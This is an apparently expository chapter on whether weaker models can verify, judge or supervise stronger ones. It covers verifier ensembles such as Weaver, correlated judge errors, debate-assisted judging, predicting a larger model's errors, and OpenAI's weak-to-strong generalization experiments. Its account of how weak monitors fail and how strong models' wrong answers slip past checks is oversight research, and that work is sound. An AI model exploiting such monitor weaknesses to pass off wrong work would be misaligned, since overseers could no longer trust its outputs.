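Automated code tests have the same problem. Iyengar compared a standard set of tests with a more thorough one and found that the standard tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, an early chat model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the ranking by ability was almost the same as the ranking by the share of wrong programs that passed.

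Verifiers that give graded scores may be less affected by this problem. Iyengar compared the scores that 19 reward models, which are verifiers that output a number, gave to solutions from the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. At a fixed cutoff, the larger generator's wrong solutions passed more often with 16 of the 19, but its correct solutions also scored higher. When Iyengar adjusted each cutoff so that 90% of correct solutions passed, the difference in how often wrong solutions passed disappeared. Best-of-N has no cutoff and compares only solutions from the same generator, so raising all their scores equally doesn't change which one is chosen. However, the comparison covers only two generators from one family, and it doesn't overturn the result for verifiers that answer only yes or no.

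### Combining many weak verifiers

If one weak verifier isn't reliable enough, several might be. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) combined 33 reward models and language-model judges in a system called Weaver. A plain average of their scores works badly because the verifiers differ by up to 37.5 points in how often they pick a right answer. Weighting the scores by each verifier's accuracy would solve this, but measuring that accuracy normally takes thousands of answers already marked right or wrong.

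Weaver estimates the accuracies from how often the verifiers agree. To see how this can work, suppose that each verifier is equally reliable on right and wrong answers and that their errors are independent. Two verifiers with accuracies a and b agree when both are correct or both are mistaken, so

agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), which rearranges to 2 · agreement − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

Three verifiers give three such equations for three unknowns, so their accuracies can be calculated without marking any answers. If A and B agree on 74% of answers, A and C on 58%, and B and C on 56%, then their accuracies must be 90%, 80% and 60%, assuming that all three do better than guessing. Weaver's version estimates each verifier's reliability separately for right and wrong answers. It needs marked answers for about 1% of the questions, mainly to estimate how often the generator is right. It then combines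 the verdicts using Bayes' rule, multiplying the odds by a verifier's t/f each time that verifier accepts the answer.

The generator in the main test was Llama 3.3 70B, which wrote 100 answers per question.

| Method | MATH | Graduate science (GPQA Diamond) | Average of four tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First answer | 78.0% | 42.9% | 68.4% |
| Most common answer | 83.0% | 47.4% | 72.2% |
| Plain average of ten top reward models | 75.4% | 41.3% | 69.1% |
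| Weaver | 93.4% | 72.1% | 87.7% |
| Perfect verifier | 98.6% | 81.0% | 91.9% |

The science result is the most surprising, because the questions require specialist knowledge, but it may not hold up well. Iyengar used the Weaver team's released scores to choose among up to 64 answers. This reached up to 93% on MATH but only about 43% on a larger set of 646 GPQA questions, less than a single call to one judge achieved. The original test and Iyengar's used different questions and different numbers of answers, so neither result disproves the other. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also tried fitting the weights separately for easy and hard questions, sorted by how often the generator was right. That information isn't available in ordinary use, and using it might account for part of the gap.

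Running 33 verifiers takes far more computing than generating the answers, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a single 400-million-parameter model to predict Weaver's combined score from the text of the question and answer. This model kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy and cut the computing needed for verification by 99.97%.

This verifier is 175 times smaller than the generator and can hardly store the knowledge that graduate science questions require. It probably learned what this generator's right and wrong answers tend to look like on this kind of question. The experiment can't rule that out, because the training and test data came from the same benchmarks, and GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions. Such a verifier could be well worth training for someone with a steady stream of similar questions in a narrow area, but the result gives little reason to trust a 400-million-parameter model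 with questions on a new subject.

### Errors that verifiers share

Weaver's calculation depends on the verifiers' errors being independent. Two copies of the same poor verifier would always agree, and the equations above would give both an accuracy of 100%. Many different verifiers also make mistakes on the same answers.

Iyengar examined eight language-model judges on 11,015 wrong answers to MATH problems. On average, a judge accepted 51% of them. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six judges, compared with the roughly 15% expected if the judges had erred independently. A majority vote can't remove errors that most of the judges share.

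Using more judges can even make verification slightly worse. When Iyengar replaced one randomly chosen judge with a majority vote of nine such calls, acceptance of right answers rose from 93.1% to 95.5%, but acceptance of wrong answers rose from 50.7% to 53.4%. The ratio of these rates, t/f, fell from 1.84 to 1.79, and accuracy hardly changed. On the GPQA questions, the nine calls helped by up to 4.8 points because the majority accepted fewer wrong answers than a single judge did. Whether a jury is worth the extra calls therefore has to be measured for each kind of question.

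Models also share mistakes when they answer questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. A judge that makes the same mistake as the generator will mark the wrong answer as correct.

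For 98.4% of the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly. A majority vote among the 15 was right on 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined cases where a cheap specialised judge was confident and wrong, and found that large language models gave the same verdict at least 96% of the time. Some of these cases may be mistakes in the answer key, which would make every competent judge look wrong in the same way. But such mistakes can't explain the results for mathematics, where the right answer is rarely in doubt.

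The obvious remedy is to pick verifiers that differ from the generator and from one another. Lu and colleagues found that verifiers were more likely to accept wrong solutions that resembled what they would write themselves. Verification helped most when the verifier came from a different model family than the generator, and least when a model checked its own work. But the available models differ only to a limited extent. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that each verifier they added to Weaver helped less than the one before, which they attributed partly to shared biases on hard questions.

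### Weak judges of stronger models

For oversight, a verifier has to recognise right answers to questions that it couldn't answer itself. Many experiments don't show that it can, because a verifier can beat a majority vote just by being good at answering the questions. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) separates the ability to choose an answer from the ability to produce one, using questions about videos. Of five verifiers that chose from the same answers, the weakest gained the most from seeing them, which suggests that a model can recognise an answer it would not have found. But weak verifiers were also swayed by the order of the answers.

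A weak judge might do better if a stronger model helps it evaluate an answer. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had weaker models judge stronger models' solutions to programming problems and visual logic puzzles. In one version, the judge read the solution and the strong model's arguments for it. In the other, it also read an independent critique by a second instance of the strong model, which was free to agree or disagree.

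The critique helped in three of the five pairings of a strong model with a weaker judge. The judge's acceptance rate for wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and it rejected about as many right ones as before. Further rounds of argument added nothing. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's claims instead of checking them. One of these two judges, with 4 billion parameters, was the smallest judge in the experiment whose size is published. With only five pairings, it's hard to say whether its size was the reason.

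A good critique makes a hard-to-check answer easy to check. If the critic names an input that makes a program fail, the judge only has to trace the program on that one input. But if the critic states that the capital of Kazakhstan is Astana, the judge can't check this by reasoning. Unless it can look the answer up, it has to choose between the claims of two more knowledgeable models.

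## Predicting whether a larger model's factual answer is correct

Most people who ask a chatbot a factual question see one answer, and its wording rarely shows whether the model recalled a fact or guessed. A *confident falsehood* is a false statement that the generator presents without expressing doubt. The generator may still have given other answers substantial probability. For example, "The capital of Kazakhstan is Almaty" expresses no doubt, although the generator in the earlier example gave Almaty a probability of only 59%.

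Asking the generator how sure it is provides limited help in predicting whether its answer is correct. In *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Pawitan and Holmes (2024) found that models strongly overstate their confidence, and that when prompted to reconsider, their second answers were often less accurate overall than their first. A separate guide could estimate the chance that an answer is right, but the knowledge it needs depends on the input it receives.

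| Job | What the guide reads | What the guide must know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predict an error in advance | The question | Which questions this generator tends to get wrong |
| Check an answer from memory | The question and the answer | The fact itself, or enough to find a wrong answer implausible |
| Check an answer against documents | The question, the answer and the documents | How to read, since the documents supply the fact |

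### What a score is good for

A guide's scores are *calibrated* if they match how often the answers are right. Of the answers that a calibrated guide scores at 80%, 80% are correct. Researchers usually measure miscalibration with the *expected calibration error*. They group answers by score, find the gap between the average score and the share of correct answers in each group, and average the gaps.

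A calibrated score can still fail to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. If a generator is right 70% of the time, a guide that scores every answer 70% is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 50% because it never ranks one answer above another.

*Selective answering* means giving only the answers that score above some cutoff. Suppose a generator answers 1,000 questions and gets 300 wrong. The software withholds the 250 answers with the lowest scores, of which 170 are wrong and 80 are right. Of the remaining 750 answers, 130 are wrong, so the error rate falls from 30% to 17%. Withholding 250 answers at random would remove about 175 right answers and leave the error rate at about 30%.

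Withholding 80 right answers to avoid 170 wrong ones is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least about half as much harm as a right answer does good (80/170, or 0.47). More generally, if a wrong answer does k times as much harm as a right one does good, the software should answer only when the chance of being right is above k/(1 + k). For k = 4, that is 80%. This rule treats the guide's score as the probability of being right, so it works only if the guide is calibrated.

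The error rate depends heavily on the guide's AUROC. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of the same width, this guide would have an AUROC of about 83%. With an AUROC of 64%, the 250 withheld answers would include only about 111 wrong ones, and the error rate would fall only to 25%.

Instead of withholding the 250 doubtful answers, the software can show them with a warning, which keeps the 80 right answers available but also shows the 170 wrong ones. Or it can search for answers to those 250 questions. If the search gets 90% of them right, the total number of right answers rises from the generator's 700 to 845, and every question still gets an answer.

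To re-rank several answers, as in best-of-N, a guide must take those answers as input. If its only input is the question, it gives "Almaty" and "Astana" the same score and can't rank one above the other.

### Predicting errors from the question alone

Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023), in *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, found early evidence that a small model can help predict a larger model's mistakes without seeing the larger model's answers. GPT-4's developers didn't release its token probabilities at the time, so the researchers took the answer from GPT-4 and the confidence from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. Llama 2 answered the same multiple-choice question, and the researchers used the probability it gave to its own choice as the score for GPT-4's answer, a method called *surrogate confidence*.

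The test used up to 250 questions from each of twelve datasets, eight of them subjects from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. To compare scores, the researchers averaged GPT-4's accuracy over every cutoff, from answering only the highest-scoring questions to answering all of them. By this measure, Llama 2's probabilities beat GPT-4's stated confidence on 9 of the 12 datasets.

The average gain was small, from 80.5% to 82.1%, and the AUROC barely changed (65.0% for stated confidence, 65.7% for the surrogate). GPT-4's stated confidence was also a weak baseline. It took only eight different values across the twelve datasets, compared with 1,456 for Llama 2's probabilities, and half of the time it was 0.9, so it couldn't rank those answers. Much of the benefit came from breaking ties. When Shrivastava and colleagues mixed 0.1% of Llama 2's probability into GPT-4's stated confidence,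 the AUROC rose to 69.2%, better than either score alone.

Another way to make stated confidence less coarse is to weight the digits a model might state by their token probabilities, instead of using only the number it wrote. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) found that this raised a similar average of accuracy over cutoffs by 2.3 points without extra computation. The method requires token probabilities, which many providers still withhold.

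Surrogate confidence works because the same questions tend to be hard for different models. Even when Llama 2 can't answer correctly, it spreads its probability over more options if a question is difficult, and GPT-4 is more likely to be wrong on those questions. The overlap is only partial, with a correlation of 0.39 between GPT-4's correctness and that of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, and 0.19 for the 13-billion-parameter version. The larger version was also the better surrogate.

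The small model doesn't need to answer the question at all. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Assessment of Weak-to-Strong Confidence Prediction in Large Language Models*, tested guides that work like this:

1. The generator answers questions with known answers, and the researchers label each answer right or wrong.
2. A smaller open model reads each question. Its hidden states yield an *embedding*, a single list of numbers that represents the whole question.
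3. The researchers train a *probe*, a very small classifier, to predict the label from the embedding.
4. For a new question, the small model and the probe estimate the chance that the generator will get it right.

This method needs only the generator's text, so it works through an ordinary API. Once the probe is trained, the small model processes the question once for each estimate.

The study covered fifteen small models, two generators and six benchmarks. With embeddings from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the AUROC was 83.4% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 64.3% on MMLU. These nearly match the two values in the bell-curve example, so the method could be very useful for one kind of question and of limited use for another. Scores were also weaker on SuperGPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level questions that require a lot of reasoning. Selective answering improved the generator's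 accuracy by up to 17.9%, though that is the best result from many combinations.

Mistakes in reasoning are plausibly harder to predict than gaps in factual knowledge. An obscure name in a trivia question is a fair sign that the generator might not know the answer, but whether a model will make a mistake in the fourth step of a derivation depends on details that a quick reading of the question doesn't reveal.

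Among the small models, larger ones were not reliably better predictors. According to Zhu, Yang and colleagues, performance depended more on *representational compatibility*, meaning how well the small model's embeddings line up with what the generator gets right and wrong. This matters because a very small classifier can draw only a simple boundary. As an invented example, suppose the generator is bad at questions about minor football clubs. If a small model's embeddings put those questions close together, the classifier can separate them from the rest. A bigger model might arrange the same questions by country, scattering the generator's failures. Similarly, in FUDGE's couplet experiment, small networks given plain text beat classifiers that used GPT-2's own last layer.

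The probes transferred poorly from one dataset to another. A probe that has learned which trivia topics a generator gets wrong has presumably learned very little about law exams. The study therefore recommends them only for questions similar to those in their training data. This condition is hard to meet in a public chatbot, because its operator has limited control over what people ask. An earlier abstract, *Weak-to-Strong Confidence Prediction*, was more optimistic, claiming that smaller models can predict a frontier model's factual accuracy "with high accuracy". The larger study supports this for trivia but hardly for exam questions.

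A guide's predictions may transfer better if they are based on the generator's behaviour rather than the question's subject. *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries* (2025) trains a simple linear model on replies to follow-up questions to predict whether the generator's original answer was right. The linear model has few inputs and no world knowledge, but it worked on datasets and model sizes outside its training data, and it often matched or beat methods that read the generator's hidden states.

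### Checking an answer from memory

A guide that also reads the answer can draw on its stored knowledge of the subject. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained such a guide from Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Eight models of 3 to 72 billion parameters answered thousands of questions, and a judge with access to the right answers graded them. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the graded answers of all eight to reply "yes" or "no" when asked whether an answer was correct. The probability of "yes" is the score. They call any system that estimates the probability that an answer is correct a *correctness model*.

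On MMLU questions, the guide predicted whether answers from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 were correct with an AUROC of 84.9%, compared with 58.4% for the larger model's own estimate. The guide's expected calibration error was also lower, at 0.025 compared with 0.200. With a limit of 5% on wrong answers, the guide allowed 30% more coverage than the larger model's estimate.

This comparison favors the guide, because it had trained on thousands of graded answers from that same Llama model, which itself had no training for the task. Qwen3-32B is a harder test, because none of its answers were in the training data and it already estimated its own correctness well, with an AUROC of 86.1%. The guide, a quarter of the size of Qwen3-32B, did at least as well, with an AUROC of 87.7%.

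Xiao and colleagues tested whether a model can predict its own mistakes better than another model can. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict their own and each other's correctness. When they saw only the question, the two did about equally well, whichever model they were predicting. When they also saw the answer, Qwen predicted both models' correctness better than Llama did. Qwen also scored higher on MMLU, with 72% compared with Llama's 66%. In this experiment, knowledge of the subject mattered for checking answers but hardly at all for predicting errors from the question alone. The result applies to a model trained to predict its own correctness, not to *hallucination probes*, which read the generator's hidden states directly.

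The researchers also varied how much of an answer the guide received. Accuracy rose by 7 points when the guide received the generator's chosen option as well as the question, and rose again when it received the full response. The wording must therefore contain clues beyond the choice itself, as when a model writes "I believe the answer is 4" instead of "4". Such clues are probably weakest for confident falsehoods, which express no doubt, although a vague or oddly detailed explanation might still indicate that the answer is false.

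A guide trained only on MMLU ranked TriviaQA answers as well as one trained on TriviaQA (AUROC of 89.6% and 89.5%). Its calibration was worse, with an expected calibration error of 0.105 compared with 0.023, but adjusting its scores with 5% of the TriviaQA data reduced the error to 0.031. The guide transferred much better than the question-only probes did, perhaps because a guide's general knowledge is useful for any factual question, unlike a record of one generator's weak topics. But this result comes from a single pair of datasets, and both draw heavily on general knowledge.

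Another way to use a second model's memory is to have it answer the question too. *Verify when Uncertain* (Xue, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) starts from *self-consistency*, the idea that a model's answers vary more when it hasn't learned the answer. The generator answers the same question ten times at a high temperature, and a small language model, trained to judge whether one statement implies another, compares the answers in pairs. In the Kazakhstan example, two random answers would name the same city only 48% of the time, a clear warning that the generator's answer may be wrong. But if the generator gave Almaty a probability of 99%, its answers would nearly always agree and the comparison would miss the error.

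To estimate how much such methods could improve, the researchers trained a neural network on the tables of pairwise comparisons, using the correct labels. Existing methods already performed nearly as well as this network, so there was little room for improvement using the generator's answers alone. Comparing those answers with ten from another model raised the achievable performance, even when the other model was weaker than the generator.

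Their practical method consults the second model only when it is likely to matter:

1. If the generator's ten answers agree strongly, the software accepts the answer.
2. If they disagree strongly, it flags the answer as probably false.
3. In between, the second model answers the question ten times, and the software accepts the generator's answer if the two sets agree closely enough.

Consulting Llama 3 70B as the second model raised the AUROC by 7 to 10 points on average. Checking 40% to 49% of the questions gave about 70% of that gain, but getting 95% of it required checking 72% to 87%. With a weaker second model, such as the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 checking Llama 3 70B, performance rose and then fell as the share of checked questions grew. Much as in sparse guidance, a weak checker helps settle doubtful cases but does harm when it overrides clear ones.

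The extra computation from checking is roughly the share of questions checked times the ratio of the checking model's size to the generator's. For a 13-billion-parameter model checking half of a 70-billion-parameter model's answers, that is 0.5 × 13/70, or about 9%. Getting ten additional answers from the generator takes more computation than the checking does.

Agreement between models is weaker evidence that an answer is correct than it looks, because models share errors. Davidson and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Flash and GPT 5.4 for past closing prices on the American stock market. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but both were wrong on the same question more than twice as often as they would have been if their errors were independent.

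### Recognising a fact without being able to state it

Using invented facts, Davidson and colleagues showed that models learn to check a fact before they can produce it. They also looked for this gap in commercial models, using basketball scores, which receive more coverage online for recent seasons than for older ones. For games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time. When it was shown scores to check, it accepted 80% of the right ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones.

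Suppose two fans remember different scores for the same game, and one of them is right. If the model's verdicts on the two claims are independent, it will accept only the right one 70% of the time (0.80 × 0.88) and only the wrong one 2.4% of the time (0.20 × 0.12). Otherwise it will accept both or neither. This is a large improvement on asking the model for the score outright. The ratio of t to f, as defined in the previous section, is 0.80/0.12, or 6.7.

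This is encouraging for a small guide, since it suggests that a weakly stored fact can be enough. But the same experiments also give a reason for caution. Davidson and colleagues compared large models with smaller versions made by *distillation*, in which a small model is trained on a larger one's output. The smaller versions kept less of the ability to reject false statements, which a guide needs to catch falsehoods, than of the ability to accept true ones.

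GPT 5.4 Nano, the smallest model tested, usually declined to answer when asked for facts that get little coverage. It declined less readily when asked whether a proposed answer to the same kind of question was correct. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that declines to answer questions it may get wrong will do the same when used as a verifier.

### Checking against documents

A small model needs far less knowledge to judge an answer if it is given a relevant passage. For *Language Models Hallucinate, but May Excel at Fact Verification* (2023), Guan, Dodge and colleagues had four models write short passages about topics in Wikipedia. FLAN-T5, a Google model with 11 billion parameters, did worst, with only 10% of the sentences in its paragraphs factual, compared with 37% for GPT-3.5. But when the researchers had language models use passages found by a search to judge whether statements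 were true, FLAN-T5 did best overall.

The table shows how often FLAN-T5 and ChatGPT correctly judged claims from FEVER, a set of true and false claims about the contents of Wikipedia. Calling every claim true would be correct 52% of the time.

| Evidence supplied | FLAN-T5 | ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 74.4% | 82.0% |
| The passage that settles the claim | 93.3% | 94.4% |
| Ten passages found by search | 93.8% | 92.8% |
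| Ten random passages | 64.8% | 61.5% |
| One sentence that contradicts the truth | 9.4% | 24.0% |

Without evidence, ChatGPT did better, presumably because it had more factual knowledge. With the right passage, the two models performed almost equally well. With search results, FLAN-T5 did better, apparently because irrelevant passages affected it less. Some of FLAN-T5's lead on other measures is less impressive because it gave graded scores, while ChatGPT could only answer true or false, which lowers ChatGPT's AUROC.

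The last row shows the risk of relying on documents. When FLAN-T5 was given one false sentence, its answer agreed with that sentence over 90% of the time. ChatGPT's greater knowledge made it only slightly less susceptible. A small model that checks claims against the open web will repeat the errors it finds there.

Model size still mattered when the reading was harder. On FEVER, scores from a FLAN-T5 with 780 million parameters correlated at 0.86 with human judgements, compared with 0.90 for the 11-billion version. On claims that players of a game had written to fool one another, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.69. Both FLAN-T5 and ChatGPT also did poorly on statements about quantities, partly because the search found the right evidence less often for these statements than for ones about people. FLAN-T5 was also worse at checking text from the larger generators, which is consistent with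 the finding that stronger models make more convincing mistakes.

A small model's lack of knowledge can be an advantage. In *CaLM* (Hsu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a large model answered questions and cited its sources. A 13-billion-parameter model then answered the same questions with access only to the cited documents. If the two answers to a question shared enough word pairs, the software accepted the large model's answer. Otherwise it kept only the statements that both answers supported, added new documents, and asked the large model to try again, up to four times in all.

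A well-sourced answer should be recoverable from its sources. A large model may give an answer it learned in training and attach a citation that doesn't support it. A checker that learned the same answer can miss the fault because it doesn't need the citation to answer correctly. A smaller checker is more likely to answer incorrectly when the citation is bad, and its disagreement with the large model exposes the problem.

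Hsu and colleagues tested questions that have more than one right answer. For example, one asks which film John Carpenter both directed and wrote the music for, and more than a dozen films qualify. They averaged the scores for correct answers and for good citations. With a large Google model as the generator, the average was 24.6 without a checker, 27.5 with the 13-billion-parameter checker, 26.4 with a 70-billion-parameter checker from the same family, and 27.2 when the generator checked itself. The average fell to 25.6 when the 13-billion-parameter checker could read all the documents instead of only the cited ones.

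These differences are modest, and the smallest checker, with 7 billion parameters, did slightly worse than the middle one. Limited factual knowledge helps a checker only if it still has good reading comprehension. The procedure also accepts a wrong answer whenever both models make the same mistake, and it can't detect errors in the sources because it tests only whether an answer follows from them.

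### Rare errors in easy-looking questions

The results on trivia are good evidence that a small model that reads only the question can predict a larger model's errors, even on facts the small model lacks. An 8-billion-parameter model can't store most of the facts that a much larger generator does, but it can learn which questions are hard. For example, it can recognise that a generator is likely to get the founding year of a provincial museum wrong without having stored the year itself.

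A guide that predicts correctness from how easy a question looks will miss the generator's errors on easy-looking questions. Suppose a generator correctly names the capitals of 192 out of 195 countries, and Kazakhstan is one of the three it gets wrong. A guide trained to predict the generator's accuracy on capitals will give all 195 questions a score of about 98%. These scores are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help find any of the three errors. To do better, the guide would need information specific to Kazakhstan, such as the fact that its capital moved in 1997.

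TruthfulQA comes close to a real test of this, because its questions about popular misconceptions often look simple. Proxy-tuning produced more truthful written answers on it, but surrogate confidence did badly. Llama 2's probabilities predicted GPT-4's errors with an AUROC of about 54%, barely better than guessing, while GPT-4's own stated confidence reached 66.5%. A model that shares a misconception will be confident in the wrong answer, so its confidence doesn't help detect the error.

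This problem may grow as generators improve, because the remaining errors are less likely to be on questions that every model finds hard. In the experiments by Shrivastava and colleagues, Llama 2's AUROC fell from 70.8% for GPT-3.5 to 67.1% for Claude 1.3 and 65.7% for GPT-4, while the generators' accuracy rose from 58.1% to 65.5% and 73.5%. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but the decline is in the expected direction.

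Reading the answer helps catch far-fetched errors, but plausible ones are harder to detect. When Davidson and colleagues asked commercial models whether a song had held a certain place in the American charts in a given week, the models were less likely to reject a song that had held that place a week earlier or later than they were to reject a random song from the top ten. Giving "Almaty" as the capital of Kazakhstan is a similar near miss, because Almaty is the former capital.

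Retrieving a document would settle the matter. Doing so only when the score is low saves money but misses cases like the question about Kazakhstan, which scores 98%. If the software also looked up a random sample of the high-scoring answers, the developer could at least estimate how many errors are getting through.

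## Teaching a large model a concept from a small model's rough labels

Developers can train a large model on examples labeled by a small one, and the large model sometimes becomes more accurate than those labels. This can happen only if the labels show which concept is meant and the large model represents that concept more precisely than the small one does. When a small model is used to filter answers instead, its mistakes carry over to the result.

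### The detective-story problem

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, posed the problem in a forum post called *Toy Problem*. Someone runs a simple topic model, which groups words that tend to occur in the same texts, on a collection of books. One of the groups corresponds to detective stories, and the person wants to use it to get GPT to write detective stories. However, the topic model's crude representation of a detective story must not limit the precision of the finished system.

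Wentworth pictures books as points in a space where detective stories form a cluster with an irregular outline. The topic model approximates the cluster with an ellipse. GPT presumably approximates the outline much better, because it predicts real books much better, but it may have no single variable that represents the cluster.

The obvious method, having GPT write many stories and keeping those the topic model accepts, fails Wentworth's condition because the output follows the ellipse. Suppose GPT writes 1,000 stories, of which 200 are detective stories. The topic model accepts 150 of the 200, along with 60 police memoirs and courtroom dramas that use the same vocabulary. Only 71% of the accepted stories are then detective stories, and generating more stories doesn't raise that share. The topic model also rejects the other 50 detective stories, including a murder mystery set in a medieval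 monastery.

One reply to the post suggested looking for the cluster in the larger model that overlaps most with the topic model's cluster. Wentworth objected that the size of the overlap depends on how one measures distance between books, and that a more complex model probably uses different features and a different measure. It is also unclear how to find clusters inside GPT.

Another reply proposed multiplying the two models' next-token probabilities, much as FUDGE and GeDi do, and then fine-tuning GPT on the resulting books so that it no longer needs the topic model. Wentworth said he would be surprised if something that simple worked reliably. The multiplication has the same flaw as filtering, because it steers GPT towards the ellipse. The fine-tuning is more promising, since GPT could learn either the ellipse or the real cluster from the same imperfect set of books. (A further reply,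 to find a steering direction in a small language model and map it into a larger one, belongs to the next section.)

Detective stories stood in for human values, which are much harder to define. Wentworth hoped for a system that could start from a good enough notion of a concept and improve that notion as its model of the world improved.

### Identifying a concept and drawing its boundary

A small model's labels *identify* a concept if they fit it better than they fit any other concept the large model might learn from them. They *draw its boundary* if they are right about individual cases, including the difficult ones. Identifying a concept is a much weaker requirement. In the example above, the topic model mislabels 110 of the 1,000 stories (the 50 it misses and the 60 it wrongly accepts), so its labels match the true category 89% of the time. These labels still identify detective stories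 if they match "crime writing in general" only 80% of the time, but they identify the wrong concept if they match crime writing 92% of the time.

A richer representation is needed when the small model can identify a concept but can't draw its boundary accurately enough for the job. If the small model can draw the boundary, as it often can for sentiment, filtering or steering with it is enough. If the labels fit a different concept better, a richer representation doesn't help, because the large model will learn that concept more precisely. The large model must also already have the right concept. Wentworth assumes it does for detective stories, since they form a real pattern in the books GPT learned from.

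### Weak-to-strong generalization

In 2023, OpenAI tested at scale whether a large model can learn more from a small model's labels than the small model knows. It called the hoped-for effect *weak-to-strong generalization*. The experiment goes like this:

1. Researchers fine-tune a small model on correct answers. This *supervisor* then labels new examples and makes some mistakes.
2. They fine-tune a large model, the *student*, on the supervisor's labels.
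3. They fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could have done.

The *performance gap recovered* (PGR) compares the three scores:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (copy trained on correct answers − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 72% and the copy trained on correct answers 80%, the student has recovered 12 of the 20 points between the supervisor and that copy, so the PGR is 60%. A student that matched its supervisor would have a PGR of zero.

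The models were untuned members of the GPT-4 family, and the largest was pretrained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest. Students beat their supervisors in nearly every pairing, but the margin varied widely.

| Task | Gap recovered by ordinary fine-tuning | Larger students |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Recovered more |
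| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% for some closely matched pairs | Recovered less |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Stayed low |

In chess, going in smaller steps helped, with each model labelling puzzles for a somewhat larger one. The same approach gave only small improvements on the language questions and none on preferences.

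OpenAI's most effective change was a *confidence loss*. Ordinary fine-tuning penalises the student for disagreeing with a label, even when the label is wrong. The confidence loss adds a term that reinforces the student's own predictions, even when they contradict the label. For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. It slightly reduced performance when the two models were close in size, presumably because the student is then less likely to be right when they disagree.

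OpenAI improved preference judgements with a different method, first training the models to predict the text of the chatbot conversations without showing them which answers people had preferred. This raised the PGR by about 10 to 20 points, even though OpenAI gave the comparison model the same extra training. The training probably helped by making the relevant qualities more prominent in the student's representation.

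Fine-tuning a large model on a weak model's flawed labels can similarly make the right concept easier to read from the large model's hidden states. On a subset of the language questions, a linear probe trained on the large model's hidden states with correct labels averaged 72%, compared with 82% for fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels. When the model was first fine-tuned on weak labels, a probe trained on correct labels reached 78%. The probe was noticeably more accurate than the fine-tuned model's own answers, which still reflected some of the weak model's mistakes.

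### Which mistakes the large model copies

A student model trained to reproduce flawed labels can correct them, which seems odd. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) explains this by examining what the student would lose by reproducing a mistake. In its running example, two crude rules replace the supervisor. One labels texts containing "incredible" as positive, and the other labels texts containing "horrible" as negative. All other texts get no label.

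Suppose ten restaurant reviews complain about slow service. Eight mention a "horrible" wait and two an "incredible" one. A small model that labels reviews by these two words marks the eight negative and the two positive, so two labels are wrong. If the student's representation puts the ten reviews so close together that it must give them all the same label, it can label them all negative and contradict two of the small model's labels, or label them all positive and contradict eight. Training favours the first option, which corrects both mistakes. A student that only counts words can reproduce every label by putting all its weight on "horrible" and "incredible", but it then learns nothing about reviews that contain neither word.

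Lang and colleagues used a linear classifier on top of a language model's representation. It did better than the rules on the texts the rules covered, and reasonably well on the rest. Their general condition is that wrongly labelled examples must have many correctly labelled neighbours, and that the student must usually give neighbours the same label. The condition fails if mistakes cluster. For example, if six of the ten complaints had mentioned an "incredible" wait, the student would have learned to label complaints about slow service as positive.

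A supervisor's value therefore depends on the student as well as on the supervisor's accuracy. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work this out exactly for simple students, such as a linear probe on fixed hidden states. They split the supervisor's average squared error into a part that the student can represent, and so inherits, and a part that it filters out. For the simplest kind of student,

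student's error = A + inherited part of the supervisor's error

where A is the error the student would make even with perfect labels. In one of their examples, supervisors with the same average error of 5 leave the student with an error of 3 in one case and 6 in another. If A is 2, for instance, inheriting 1 of the 5 gives 3, while inheriting 4 gives 6, which is worse than the supervisor. Someone choosing between supervisors could thus do better with the less accurate one, if its mistakes are of a kind the student can't represent.

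Li and Cai also prove that even unlimited unlabelled examples aren't always enough to determine which supervisor is better. They construct two cases where the available data are identical but the better supervisor is different. A modest number of correct labels can identify the better one, and the number needed depends on how many differences between the supervisors remain unresolved rather than the size of the student's representation. The proofs don't cover fine-tuning a whole language model, which changes the student's representation.

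OpenAI's students did copy their supervisors' mistakes. In many cases, they agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had seen every training example once. Stopping training at the best moment would have added about 15 points to the PGR on language questions, but finding that moment requires correct labels. Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did.

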